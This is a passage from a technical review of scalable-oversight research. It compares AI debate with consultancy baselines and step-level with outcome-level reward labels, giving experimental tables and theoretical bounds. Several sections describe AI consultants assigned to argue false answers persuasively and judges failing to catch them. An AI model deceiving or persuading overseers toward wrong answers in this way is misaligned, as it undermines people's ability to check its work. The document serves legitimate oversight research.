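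### Visible-information tests in 2026

Khan and colleagues suggested testing weaker judges again once better models were available. Several teams have since published experiments with newer models and no hidden text. Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helped the judge on programming and logic problems with some pairs of models but not others. Carro and colleagues found that debate improved people's answers but not those of weaker AI judges. This fits the suspicion that the AI judges of 2024 were part of the problem.

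The two-point gain that Kenton and colleagues found in their 2026 training experiment also came from problems with nothing hidden. In the direct-rating condition, the judge had the whole solution, and nobody had a calculator or search tool. The judge also had instructions to reject any solution that relied on an advanced outside result without proving it, which limits a model's ability to win by citing sources the judge can't check.

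The format of the discussion may also affect judges' accuracy. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), models worked together to find the exact point on which they disagreed and examine the evidence for each side, instead of defending fixed positions. Non-expert judges were 62.1% accurate with this method and 49.2% accurate with standard debate. These figures don't show whether either method is better than direct judgement, but they fit the earlier finding that letting debaters argue freely can help the side that is wrong.

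The two-point gain in the maths experiment is better evidence that arguing helps than the 28-point gain on stories, because nothing was hidden in the maths experiment. Extra computation may account for some of the maths gain.

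## Choosing a one-sided baseline for debate

A judge who reads a debate gets help from two stronger models that a judge who answers alone doesn't have. If judges do better with debate, an explanation from any capable model might have helped them just as much. To find out whether the opponent matters, an experimenter needs a baseline in which the judge hears from one stronger model and nobody argues back.

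Most researchers have used some version of consultancy, and the result can depend on which version they choose. In one experiment, debate beat the weakest version by 9 percentage points and the strongest by 2.

### How consultancy became the usual baseline

Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people, 12 of them undergraduates on New York University's debate team, to serve as debaters, consultants and judges. The judge could not read the story but could question the debaters or consultant. The judge gave a probability for each answer after every round and decided when to stop. Each debater could write 750 characters per round, of which 250 could be quotation. Consultants had twice those limits, so the maximum text per round was the same in both conditions.

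| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 154 | 96 |
| Judge accuracy | 84% | 74% |
| Average number of rounds | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| New quotation per round | 362 characters | 402 characters |
| Share of the story revealed | 3.5% | 5.8% |

The difference in accuracy was statistically significant (p = 0.04). Debates took about 68% as many rounds as consultancies, but the reduction in text was probably smaller, because debaters together wrote about 1,300 characters per round and consultants wrote about 1,000.

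Judges in consultancy saw more of the story and still did worse, so the amount of source material can't explain debate's lead. The choice of material might explain it, because consultancy has no opponent to quote what the consultant leaves out. Michael and colleagues read the sessions in which judges chose wrongly and found that in 52% of the consultancy errors, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant.

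The comparison was not fully controlled. The researchers began collecting debates in February 2023 but added consultancy only in June, and the group of participants changed over those months.

Debate's advantage over consultancy depends partly on how well the consultant lies. When GPT-4 replaced humans as debater and consultant, debate no longer beat consultancy. Accuracy was 78% for debate and 80% for consultancy. GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges, who were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and only 74% of the time when it argued for the right one. Human consultants arguing for the wrong answer, by contrast, fooled the judge 40% of the time.

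Consultancy is handicapped because the judge hears only one side's evidence and the consultant must defend the wrong answer half the time. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues argue that beating this baseline shows little more than that hearing both sides is better than sometimes hearing only the wrong one. Kenton and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy across all their tasks, but they also think consultancy is probably a weak baseline.

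The even split makes sense because it starts a judge in consultancy at even odds, as in debate, where one of the two debaters always has the right answer. A judge who believes everything the consultant says scores only 50%. The split also gives the experimenter plenty of cases in which the AI is wrong, which would otherwise be rare with a good model.

The drawback is that the accuracy figure then describes an AI that is wrong half the time. If human consultants with the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time, an average of 74% implies that judges believed about 88% of consultants with the right answer. Suppose judges went on behaving in exactly this way, but the consultant had the right answer 90% of the time:

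$$0.9 \times 0.88 + 0.1 \times 0.60 \approx 0.85$$

Consultancy would then score about as well as debate, although nobody's judgement had improved.

### Letting the consultant choose its answer

Open consultancy lets the AI choose which answer to defend, so it is no longer forced to defend wrong ones. In the original form of the method, developers also train the AI to be as convincing as possible. The case for this method is that such an AI will pick whichever answer it can defend better, even if it doesn't care about the truth.

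Suppose an AI consultant's best argument for the true answer would convince the judge 70% of the time, and its best argument for the false answer 60%. To have the best chance of winning, the consultant should choose the true answer. Developers could then take its choice as the answer and be right on every question of this kind. If they assigned the answers instead, the judge would be right 70% of the time when the consultant had the true answer and 40% when it had the false one, or 55% on average.

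When the false answer is easier to defend, the AI will always choose it, and open consultancy will always be wrong. But assigned consultancy would also do worse than chance on those questions, because with the two percentages swapped, the judge would be right 45% of the time.

Letting the AI choose its answer also lets it reason before committing to one. If a claim depends on a long calculation, an AI with an assigned answer has little reason to work through it in front of the judge, since half the time the result would hurt its case. An AI that chooses its own answer may do the calculation first and then defend the result. On such questions, open consultancy could even outperform debate.

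Defenders of debate reply that how convincing an argument is depends on who else is speaking. In a debate, the judge has to choose, so the two sides' chances of winning add up to 100%. A judge who hears consultants separately might accept both a proof that a number is prime and an equally fluent proof that it isn't. Open consultancy relies on the truth being more convincing, but we may have no reason to expect that when the consultant has no opponent. This reply is strongest when the judge lacks expertise, and weaker when the judge could check the argument but is short of time.

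A judge may also stop checking an AI that is nearly always right. Developers could respond by focusing supervision on cases where the AI is likely to be wrong, which would bring its chance of being right in the supervised cases back towards even. If the consultant can choose its answer, a fair comparison should let a debater choose too.

Kenton and colleagues made that comparison but did not train the consultant to persuade. In their *open debate*, one debater defends the answer the model would give if asked directly, and an opponent has to defend the other. In open consultancy, judges were just as convinced when the consultant chose the wrong answer as when it chose the right one. In open debate, judges rejected wrong choices much more often but also rejected a few more right ones. According to *Confirmation bias*, neither method had a consistent advantage in overall accuracy.

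Some invented numbers show how both findings can be true. Say that debate costs the judge 5 points of accuracy when the AI is right and gains 30 points when it is wrong. If the AI is right 70% of the time, debate comes out ahead by

$$0.3 \times 30 - 0.7 \times 5 = 5.5$$

points. If the AI is right 90% of the time, debate falls behind by 1.5 points, though it catches wrong answers just as well as before. An experimenter who lets the AI choose should therefore report accuracy separately for its right and wrong choices.

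### From one consultant to a debate

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* uses a series of baselines between consultancy and debate. Its 433 questions were about stories hidden from the judge. One copy of a small model, Llama 3 8B, was trained to win debates and another to persuade as a lone consultant. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo trained on human verdicts. Before this training, it had agreed with the consultant 72% of the time, which would have made consultancy too easy to beat.

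*Single consultancy* is the usual version in which a consultant argues for an assigned answer. In *ensembled consultancy*, the judge hears a consultant for each answer in separate sessions, and the researchers average the two judgements. *Double consultancy* puts both cases into one transcript. Debate does too, but each side reads the other's opening speech before writing its second and final one.

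Averaging helps even a gullible judge. Suppose the right answer is A. The judge gives A an 80% chance after hearing A's consultant, and gives B a 70% chance after hearing B's. The average probability for A is

$$\frac{80\% + 30\%}{2} = 55\%$$

so the ensemble picks A. With a single consultant, the judge would have been wrong whenever the consultant argued for B.

The table gives judge accuracy averaged over stages of the models' training. The easier questions are the 66% on which the debating model, early in its training, chose to defend the right answer when the researchers gave it the choice.

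| Format | What it adds | All questions | Easier | Harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | One side's case | 68% | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Ensembled consultancy | The other side's case, judged separately | 72% | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| Double consultancy | Both cases side by side | 75% | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | Replies, and training against an opponent | 77% | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Debate beat single consultancy by 9 points, and using double consultancy as the baseline instead reduced that lead by 7 points. Most of the lead therefore came from hearing both cases and being able to compare them, which doesn't require the two sides to interact. Debate's lead over double consultancy nearly disappeared on the easier questions but was 3.7 points on the harder ones, so any further benefit from having an opponent is mainly on harder questions.

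The last 2 points can't safely be credited to rebuttal, because the debaters and consultants had also trained differently. The researchers trained the consultants only to win single consultancy, then reused them for the ensembled and double versions.

Another experiment separated the effect of rebuttal from the effect of training by giving each side one turn. Neither side can reply to the other in one turn, so debate and double consultancy have the same format and differ only in how the models were trained. The equal accuracy after one and two turns already suggests that the replies weren't helping. At the start of training, one-turn debate and double consultancy also produced equal accuracy. From the halfway point, every saved version of the debater produced higher accuracy than every saved version of the consultant, and the difference was statistically significant for all but the final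 consultant.

In the main experiment, training the debaters raised judge accuracy by 4 points, while training the consultants produced no clear trend in accuracy. Fully trained debaters quoted 96% more words from the story than they had at the start. Trained consultants quoted less, though this result was barely significant, and 98% of what they quoted in their second speech repeated quotes from their first.

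Judges of the trained debaters saw more of the story, so the gain from training may also come partly from this extra information. An experimenter could test whether the arguments improved too by holding the number of quoted words constant throughout training.

The debaters' skills also transferred better to a new judge. The researchers compared each model version's win rate with the training judge to its win rate with GPT-4o, which had no training as a judge. The correlation between the two rates was 0.98 for debaters but 0.51 for consultants, so consultants had probably learned some tricks that worked only on the training judge.

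### When the judge can see the whole solution

Elasky and colleagues used open consultancy as their main baseline for tasks with no hidden information. The consultant defends its own solution, so it never has to argue for an answer it rejects. The critic in the debate condition is likewise free to agree or disagree with the solution.

In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) first tested five pairings of a stronger debating model with a weaker judge, on programming and on logic puzzles. They then added three pairings on competition maths. The table shows the judge's macro-F1 score in four conditions.

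| Task | Debater / judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Solution and critic's opening | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
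| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

In the first three rows, debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points (hundredths of macro-F1). Elasky and colleagues give the range as 7 to 16, because debate's lead with the larger Qwen pair halved when they simplified the judge's instructions. The other two code pairings showed no measurable gain, though the experiment could have missed a gain of up to about 3 to 5 points.

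Elasky and colleagues think debate helps only if the critic is better at marking solutions than the judge is when it sees only the solution, and the judge checks what the critic says. In the three successful pairings, the judge had done its own checking in at least 91% of the correct full-debate verdicts the researchers reviewed. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82% of its correct consultancy verdicts but only 31% of its correct debate verdicts, where it tended to summarize the critic's view. Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment can't show which matters more.

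It also leaves open how much the judge contributes. In the successful pairings, the judge's score was within 3 points of the critic's own, as we would expect if the judge mostly copied the critic's verdict. In the later results on the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall (the share of relevant cases it identified) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong, which is also consistent with copying. Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judge is mainly rubber-stamping, despite instructions to verify the solution for itself.

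If developers can trust the critic, they could just ask it, so a useful extra baseline is the critic's verdict with no judge. If they can't trust it, this experiment provides little evidence about whether the judge would catch a dishonest critic, because the critic had no assigned side and no reason to mislead. A commenter on the post objected that the method was a grader with extra steps, not the adversarial debate that scalable oversight needs. Elasky and colleagues agreed that it wasn't adversarial and said they want to train models under both adversarial and non-adversarial rules.

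Rebuttals added nothing measurable. In the three successful pairings from the original experiment, the judge gave the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases whether it read the whole debate or only the critic's opening. The one-turn result on hidden stories was similar, although the tasks and models were quite different. Neither experiment rules out that the prospect of a rebuttal makes models argue more honestly during training.

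The maths results depend heavily on the choice of one-sided baseline. Against full consultancy, debate leads by 15.5, 6.4 and 3.4 points in the three pairings. Against a judge who reads only the solution, it leads by 4.9 points in the first, is level in the second and trails by 5 in the third. All three judges did worse when they also read the consultant's defence of its work, and Elasky and colleagues found from the transcripts that the consultant often talked judges into accepting wrong solutions. Much of debate's apparent gain on maths therefore arose because consultancy made the judges worse.

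The size of the lead also depends on the score used. For the larger Qwen pair, the lead on maths is 15.5 points in macro-F1 but only 2.5 points in plain accuracy, because macro-F1 gives the rarer kind of solution as much weight as the common kind.

Elasky and colleagues also ran a preliminary check they call double consultancy. Two consultants each solve the programming problem and defend their solution without seeing the other's work, and the judge marks both solutions. The score was 2.1 points higher than with a single consultant for the larger Qwen pair, which was not significant, and 5.6 points lower for the smaller pair.

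Despite the shared name, this control differs from the double consultancy in the story experiments. In those experiments, the judge hears a case for each of two competing answers, so the second consultant supplies evidence against the first. In this control, the second consultant defends its own solution, which may be the same as the first consultant's. The check makes it less likely that debate won just because an extra model was working on the problem, but it doesn't show how a judge would do with a one-sided case against the solution.

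### People who know the AI is usually right

Human judges often know something about an AI's record, and assigned consultancy hides that record by making the AI wrong half the time. *Confirmation bias* reports two experiments in which people knew that the AI was usually but not always right. Its actual accuracy was 75%.

In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four two-option questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. Everyone could question GPT-3.5 before giving a final answer. Half first read an AI-written argument for each option, much as in double consultancy. This group's final accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the arguments had no significant effect on how much people improved. In an exploratory analysis, the arguments did help on questions the AI had got wrong, which resembles what Kenton and colleagues saw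 in open debate.

In the second experiment, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions over several weeks, researching each question online for about 20 minutes. Everyone saw GPT-4's answer and its reasoning. Half also received a list of questions, written by the same model, to guide their checking. Accuracy was 73% with the list and 74% without it. After their research, people were more confident in the AI's answer than before, even when it was wrong.

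Accepting every answer would have given 75% accuracy, so open consultancy is hard to beat on accuracy when the AI is good. Such blind trust doesn't raise the agent score difference, which compares (as a difference of natural logs) how strongly the judge believes the AI when it defends the true answer and when it defends the false one.

In a hypothetical example, two judges listen to a consultant that is right 90% of the time, and each probability is the chance that the judge accepts the consultant's answer.

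| | Chance of accepting a true answer | Chance of accepting a false answer | Accuracy | Agent score difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful judge | 0.88 | 0.40 | 85% | 0.79 |
| Trusting judge | 0.95 | 0.70 | 88.5% | 0.31 |

The trusting judge is more accurate, but the careful one gives the AI a much stronger reason to tell the truth. The agent score difference also doesn't depend on how often the AI chooses the right answer, so an experimenter can use it to compare assigned and open versions of a method.

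Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 grade-school maths questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They used a version based on squared errors, on which a perfect judge would score 2. Debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, depending on its format. Consultancy in which the judge could ask questions scored between 0.28 and 0.37, about one point lower. But a judge who read a single one-sided argument and asked nothing scored 1.23, and a judge who answered alone scored 1.24, both less than 0.2 below debate.

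They suspect that asking questions made the judge easier to manipulate. But the instructions also differed. Only the prompt for the interactive consultants said that it didn't matter whether their arguments were correct. Like assigned consultancy, the measure relies on models that can lie well on request, and GPT-4's failures as a dishonest consultant show that models can't always do this.

### Matching the baseline to the claim

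The best baseline has everything that debate has except the feature the claim is about.

| Claim | Baseline |
|---|---|
| Debate is better than asking one AI and judging its reply | Open consultancy, with the AI trained to persuade, plus the score for accepting every answer |
| Debate protects a judge when the AI is defending a wrong answer | Assigned consultancy, with separate results for right and wrong answers |
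| Being able to reply to an opponent helps the judge | Double consultancy, using the same debaters but hiding their speeches from each other |
| Training against an opponent produces better arguments | Models trained as consultants, writing one turn each in the same format as the debaters |
| A critic helps a judge check work that both can see | The work with no defence, plus the critic's own verdict |

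The debate and the baseline have to use the same rule for who chooses the answer. If the consultant can pick its answer and the debaters can't, the consultant will usually defend the correct answer, while one debater must always defend a wrong one. Any difference in accuracy would then combine the effect of having an opponent with the effect of letting the consultant choose.

A team that can run only one consultancy baseline for questions with two competing answers should usually choose double consultancy. It takes as many speeches as a debate of the same length and gives the judge a case for each side. If debate still wins with the same models, its lead must come from the two sides reading and answering each other, or from chance.

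## Comparing process feedback with outcome feedback

Process feedback, like debate, has clearly outperformed a simpler method in some comparisons. Reward models trained on step labels often identify correct answers better than reward models trained on labels that only mark the final answer right or wrong. But the two kinds of label usually differ in what the grader reads, how much detail the grader records, and where the verdict comes from. Any of these differences could explain the advantage.

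| Way of labelling | What the grader reads | Detail of the label | Source of the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer check | The final answer | One mark per solution | An answer key |
| Whole-solution marking | Every step | One mark per solution | A person or a model |
| Step marking | Every step, sometimes with the correct answer to hand | The position of the first error | A person or a model |
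| Monte Carlo labelling | The final answers of new attempts that continue from a step | One mark per step | An answer key |

An experiment that compares an answer check with step marking by a person changes the grader, what the grader sees, and the level of detail in the feedback all at once. Whole-solution marking and step marking by the same grader differ only in detail. Monte Carlo labelling produces step labels without anyone reading the steps.

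### How much a label says

Suppose half of a set of eight-step solutions are right, and the first error in a wrong solution is equally likely to be at any of the eight steps. A right-or-wrong mark carries 1 bit. A label that gives the position of the first error carries

$$1 + \tfrac12 \log_2 8 = 2.5$$

bits on average. Either label gives 1 bit for a right solution, but for a wrong one the step label gives 4, because it also picks out one step from eight.

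The difference is larger on hard problems. If nine solutions in ten are wrong, a right-or-wrong mark carries only 0.47 bits, because the mark is usually "wrong". The step label carries 3.17 bits, almost seven times as much. Lightman and colleagues also note that when most solutions contain an error, another "wrong" mark gives a reward model little information.

If a solution is marked right exactly when every step is sound, the step label is more informative than the mark in Blackwell's sense, because anyone who has the label can work out the mark. When the mark comes from an answer key, the step label doesn't always determine it, because a solution with a faulty step can still reach the right answer.

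Suppose a team wants to compare 1,000 step labels with a fair number of right-or-wrong marks. It could use 1,000 marks to match the number of labels, 2,500 to match the number of bits, or as many as the same money would buy. That last number depends on the grader. A person without an answer key must read a solution until the first mistake to know that it is wrong, so a mark costs about as much as a step label and the team gets about 1,000 marks. A program with an answer key could produce a million marks for less than the step labels cost.

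Each of these comparisons is fair for a different purpose. Comparing the methods on equal numbers of solutions suits a team that has a fixed set of solutions and wants to know what to ask graders for. Comparing them at equal cost suits a team deciding how to spend its budget. Comparing them at equal bits comes closest to testing why step labels do better, because if they still win, the amount of information can't be the whole reason.

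The number of bits in a label is only a rough guide to how much a reward model can learn from it. A label recording each solution's word count would carry many bits, but a reward model would learn nothing about mathematics from it. The count of 2.5 also assumes that the grader always finds the first error.

### Right answers and sound reasoning

Uesato and colleagues compared process and outcome feedback on grade-school maths problems, using a model with 70 billion parameters. They measured *final-answer error*, the share of problems the model got wrong, and *trace error*, the share of correctly answered problems whose solution contained at least one wrong step. Checking answers against a key doesn't reveal trace errors. In one example, the model was asked how many face masks a man uses in two days. It wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and still reached the right answer, 12.

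The most outcome-based model started with five worked examples in its prompt and then learned only from whether its final answers were right. The most process-based one learned to imitate complete solutions written by people. Each model made 96 attempts at every problem, and either a majority vote or a reward model chose among them.

| What the model learned from | What chose the answer | Final-answer error | Trace error |
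|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human-written solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Scores from an outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |

In the first two rows, the model trained on final answers had a final-answer error only about one percentage point higher than the model trained on human-written solutions, although its labels were one to four tokens per question and the solutions ran to hundreds. Its trace error was much higher, at 19.8% against 11.4%. These trace figures are imprecise because they come from 200 problems per model and the raters often disagreed. The 19.8% is the average of 7.9%, which counts an error only when both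 raters saw it, and 31.7%, which counts an error when at least one did.

"Process" in those two rows means imitating solutions, not marking steps. The fourth and fifth rows are closer to a test of marking steps, because the same model wrote the solutions and only the reward model changed. The process reward model did better by less than a point on both measures.

That comparison isn't matched either. The outcome reward model learned from 96 solutions to each of about 7,100 problems. The process reward model started as a copy of the trained outcome model and then learned from step labels on 1,560 more solutions, so it had all the outcome information too. The people who wrote the step labels could also read a reference solution. These advantages all favour process feedback, so the small gain is hard to read as evidence that step labels have a large effect. It also isn't good evidence against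 a large effect, because there were so few step labels.

Uesato and colleagues also found that the outcome reward model had partly learned to recognize correct steps. Its scores agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the outcome labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. They suspect that recognizing a sound step is easier for a model than working out the final answer internally. This would explain the last row of the table, where training on the outcome reward model's scores reduced trace error to 5.5% without any human step labels or human-written solutions beyond the five examples. They warn that the effect may be specific to mathematics, where faulty steps seldom lead to right answers.

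### The same solutions with three kinds of label

Lightman and colleagues found a much larger advantage for step labels, using a stronger model (GPT-4), harder competition problems and far more labels. They tested the reward models on recent exam questions in calculus, chemistry, physics and competition maths, with each model choosing among 100 attempts at every question. The process reward model chose a correct answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model and 61.3% for a majority vote.

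The two reward models were trained on sets that shared no solutions. The outcome reward model was trained on 100 randomly sampled solutions to each problem. The process reward model was trained on about 75,000 solutions in total, roughly a tenth as many. The researchers mostly picked solutions that the current process reward model rated highly despite their wrong answers, so only 14% of the collected solutions reached a right answer. In a later test, they estimated that choosing solutions in a similar way made step labels 2.6 times as data-efficient.

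Lightman and colleagues acknowledge that the two training sets are not comparable, so the large-scale result mixes the effect of step labels with the effect of well-chosen examples. They couldn't train the outcome reward model on the chosen solutions alone because almost all of them were wrong, and mixing in random solutions did not improve the model. The human labellers knew the correct final answer, though they had no reference solution, so the step labels also drew on the answer key.

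Lightman and colleagues' rule of stopping at the first mistake considerably reduces the information in step labels. In the eight-step example, an average of 3.5 steps follow the first error. If each of these steps were as likely to be right as wrong, labelling them too would add an average of 3.5 bits per wrong solution and raise the average across all solutions from 2.5 bits to 4.25.

To remove the differences between the training sets, Lightman and colleagues ran a smaller experiment in which their large process reward model replaced the human labellers. They sampled between 1 and 200 solutions per problem from a small model and labelled the same solutions in three ways:

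- The large model marked each step, up to the first one it considered wrong.
- The large model marked the whole solution right only if it considered every step right.
- A program checked the final answer.

They then trained small reward models on each set of labels and had the models choose among 500 attempts at each test problem. Step labels gave the best results at every amount of data. Whole-solution marks from the large model came second, noticeably ahead of the answer check.

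Using two outcome baselines separates two of the effects. The whole-solution marks and the answer checks are equally detailed, so the gap between them measures the value of a grader that reads the reasoning. Lightman and colleagues attribute this gap to the answer check accepting solutions that reach the right answer through faulty steps. The step labels and the whole-solution marks come from the same grader reading the same text, so the gap between them measures the value of more detailed feedback. If the researchers had used only the answer check as a baseline, they would have credited both effects to process feedback.

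This is the best evidence that detailed labels help by themselves. But the comparison uses the same number of labelled solutions for both methods, and step labels still carry more bits. The existing results would be enough for an equal-bits comparison between a process reward model trained on some number of solutions and an outcome reward model trained on two or three times as many. Lightman and colleagues note that a small amount of process feedback and a large amount of outcome feedback gave similar performance, which they think reconciles their results with those of Uesato and colleagues.

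The training recipes also differed. According to the paper, outcome reward models were trained for one pass through the data to predict the same label after every token, and they scored a solution by their last prediction. Process reward models were trained for two passes to predict a label after each step, and they scored a solution by multiplying the step probabilities. These choices suit the two kinds of label, but they could account for part of the gap.

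The test probably didn't favour step labels, because it counted correct final answers, which is what the answer check trains a reward model to predict.

### Step labels made from final answers

Human step labels are expensive, so many researchers now generate step labels automatically. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) sorts the sources of labels into people, automatic methods and mixtures of the two. Some automatic methods use only the answer key, so they can help test whether process feedback's advantage over outcome feedback comes from step detail or from extra information. If process feedback keeps its advantage with these labels, the step detail itself must be useful. If it doesn't, the advantage may have depended on a grader that understood the steps.

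Monte Carlo labelling is the best-known method of this kind. A model continues from a given step several times, and the step's label records how often the model reaches the right answer. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) points out that such labels "remain anchored" to the final answer.

Lu, Dou and colleagues (2024), in *AutoPSV*, found a way to label steps with fewer resources. They trained a verifier on final answers and recorded its confidence after every step. If confidence fell by half or more from one step to the next (from 0.8 to 0.3, for example), they labelled the new step as an error. They then trained a verifier on these step labels. The verifiers were tested on grade-school maths, where they chose among five solutions written by one of three models. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

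| Labels | Mistral | Mixtral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Retraining test* | | | |
| Final answers | 60.7 | 74.1 | 85.0 |
| Step labels derived from the first verifier | 59.1 | 71.4 | 83.7 |
| *Main test* | | | |
| Final answers | 61.2 | 74.9 | 84.9 |
| Monte Carlo step labels | 60.8 | 75.1 | 84.9 |
| Final answers, then derived step labels | 61.4 | 76.0 | 85.2 |

In the retraining test, step labels did 1.3 to 2.7 points worse than the final-answer labels they came from. We would expect this if converting confidence scores into right-or-wrong step labels loses information and adds none. Monte Carlo labels matched final-answer labels, but making them took about 22 times as many tokens as the other step-labeling method on these problems and about 79 times as many on competition problems.

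Adding derived step labels to final-answer training helped slightly, by 0.2 to 1.1 points. The verifier also received extra training in that condition, so a fair control would give another verifier the same amount of extra training on final-answer labels.

Lu and colleagues gained another 1.6 to 2.1 points by labelling the steps of solutions to 7,000 new problems that had no answer key. They count this as an advantage of step labels, since neither Monte Carlo labelling nor training on final answers can use such problems. But the first verifier could also have scored each new solution as a whole. Without that control, the gain may come from the additional problems rather than the step labels.

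### When the test changes the winner

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares reward models of the same size trained on three sets of step labels: Monte Carlo labels, labels from a 72-billion-parameter model that read each step, and the human labels published by Lightman and colleagues. The Monte Carlo and model-written labels covered the same 860,000 solutions.

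Each reward model was tested in two ways. In the first, it chose the best of eight solutions and was scored only on that solution's final answer. The second was ProcessBench, a benchmark that requires the model to find the first wrong step in a solution or conclude that there isn't one. The ProcessBench score, F1, combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on correct ones.

| Source of step labels | Solutions labelled | Right answer chosen from eight | ProcessBench F1 |
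|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Model that read the steps | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The ranking of the three reward models reverses between the two tests. The model trained on Monte Carlo labels did best when only final answers counted and worst at finding errors. Scores in the first test were close, and a majority vote beat all three models with 66.2%. The differences were large in the second test, where the model trained on human labels did best with less than a third of the data.

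Zhang and colleagues explain this by what the labels measure. A person marks whether a step is correct. A Monte Carlo label estimates whether the model will go on to reach the right answer, which is a prediction about the future. Suppose a step is wrong, but the model notices and recovers in 10% of its continuations. Zhang and colleagues made eight continuations and counted a step as correct if any of them succeeded, so this step would pass with probability

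$$1 - 0.9^8 \approx 57\%$$

A correct step in a hard problem, where the model succeeds only 10% of the time, would also pass 57% of the time. A grader could distinguish these two steps by reading them, but not from the label alone.

This weakness hardly matters when only the final answer counts, but it matters a great deal for solutions that reach the right answer through a faulty step. Zhang and colleagues tested reward models on such solutions from ProcessBench. A model trained on a public set of Monte Carlo labels found the error in 3.8% of cases on average, while one trained on the human labels found it in 38.2%. Several published process reward models had largely gone back to judging the final answer, giving the last step the lowest score in more than 40% of solutions.

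Only the Monte Carlo and model-written labels in this study are matched. They cover the same solutions at the same level of detail, so the 6.4-point gap between them on ProcessBench reflects their source. Monte Carlo labels did better on grade-school problems (74.0 against 60.9) but worse on the hardest ones (19.8 against 36.1). The human labels cover different solutions to different problems, so we can't attribute their 10-point lead to the labellers alone.

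Step labels lose most of their advantage for choosing correct answers when the labels are derived from final answers. Their advantage for finding errors depends on whether a competent person or model read the steps.

### Can outcomes teach as much in principle?

These experiments leave open whether final outcomes lack the necessary information or whether the methods fail to extract it. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved that under certain conditions, the amount of data needed to learn from outcomes exceeds the amount needed to learn from step rewards by at most a factor that grows polynomially with the number of steps.

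In this setting, every step earns a reward, but the learner sees only the steps and the total reward. The learner looks for the reward function whose step rewards sum most closely to the observed totals. This can work because different attempts share steps. If opening move A followed by C scores 0.9 in total, and B followed by C scores 0.4, then A must be worth 0.5 more than B, although nobody scored either move separately.

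Their theorem bounds the error in the estimated value of a *policy*, which is a rule for choosing steps:

$$|\hat J(\pi) - J(\pi)| \lesssim H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C \log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{N}}$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is the average total reward that policy $\pi$ earns, and $\hat J(\pi)$ is its estimate. $H$ is the number of steps, $N$ the number of scored attempts, $|\mathcal R|$ the number of candidate reward functions, and $\delta$ the probability that the bound fails. The symbol $\lesssim$ leaves out a constant. The bound requires the true reward function to be among the candidates.

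The *coverage coefficient* $C$ measures how well the data represent what the policy does. It is the largest ratio, across all steps in all situations, of how often the policy takes a step to how often that step appears in the data. If the policy often takes steps that are rare in the data, $C$ is large and the guarantee is weak.

The differences allowed by "up to polynomial factors" can also be large. To keep the error constant, the bound requires $N$ to grow with $H^3$, so solutions twice as long could need eight times as many labels. Step labels could therefore save a team most of its budget even if the theorem holds.

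A Monte Carlo label uses outcomes to estimate the chance of success *after* a step. Alongside the theorem, Jia and colleagues proved that training a model to maximize the sum of these values can produce the wrong behaviour. The *change* in expected success that a step brings, known as its advantage, is a safe reward. Part of the problem with Monte Carlo labels may therefore be how researchers use them.

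Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. Emadi asks how many final outcomes someone would need to tell whether a particular early step was good or bad. Each later step blurs the difference, because a good start can still go wrong and a bad one may recover. If at most a fraction $\eta$ of the difference survives each step, the number of outcomes needed is at least

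$$n \ge \frac{(1-\epsilon)^2}{\eta^{\,H-t}\,\Delta^2}$$

where $H-t$ is the number of steps remaining, $\Delta^2$ measures how different the good and bad cases are just after the step, and $\epsilon$ is the allowed error. With $\eta = 0.7$, $\Delta^2 = 0.1$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, a step 20 places from the end requires about 10,000 outcomes. A step 40 places from the end requires about 13 million.

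Collecting more outcomes therefore extends the reach only slowly. With $\eta = 0.9$, doubling the number of outcomes extends it by fewer than seven steps. Checking the work partway through is much more effective, because the signal then has to last only until the next check. For a solution of 100 steps with $\eta = 0.7$, $\Delta^2 = 0.1$ and a million outcomes, the reach is about 32 steps, so at least three evenly spaced checks are necessary, but labels for every step are not.

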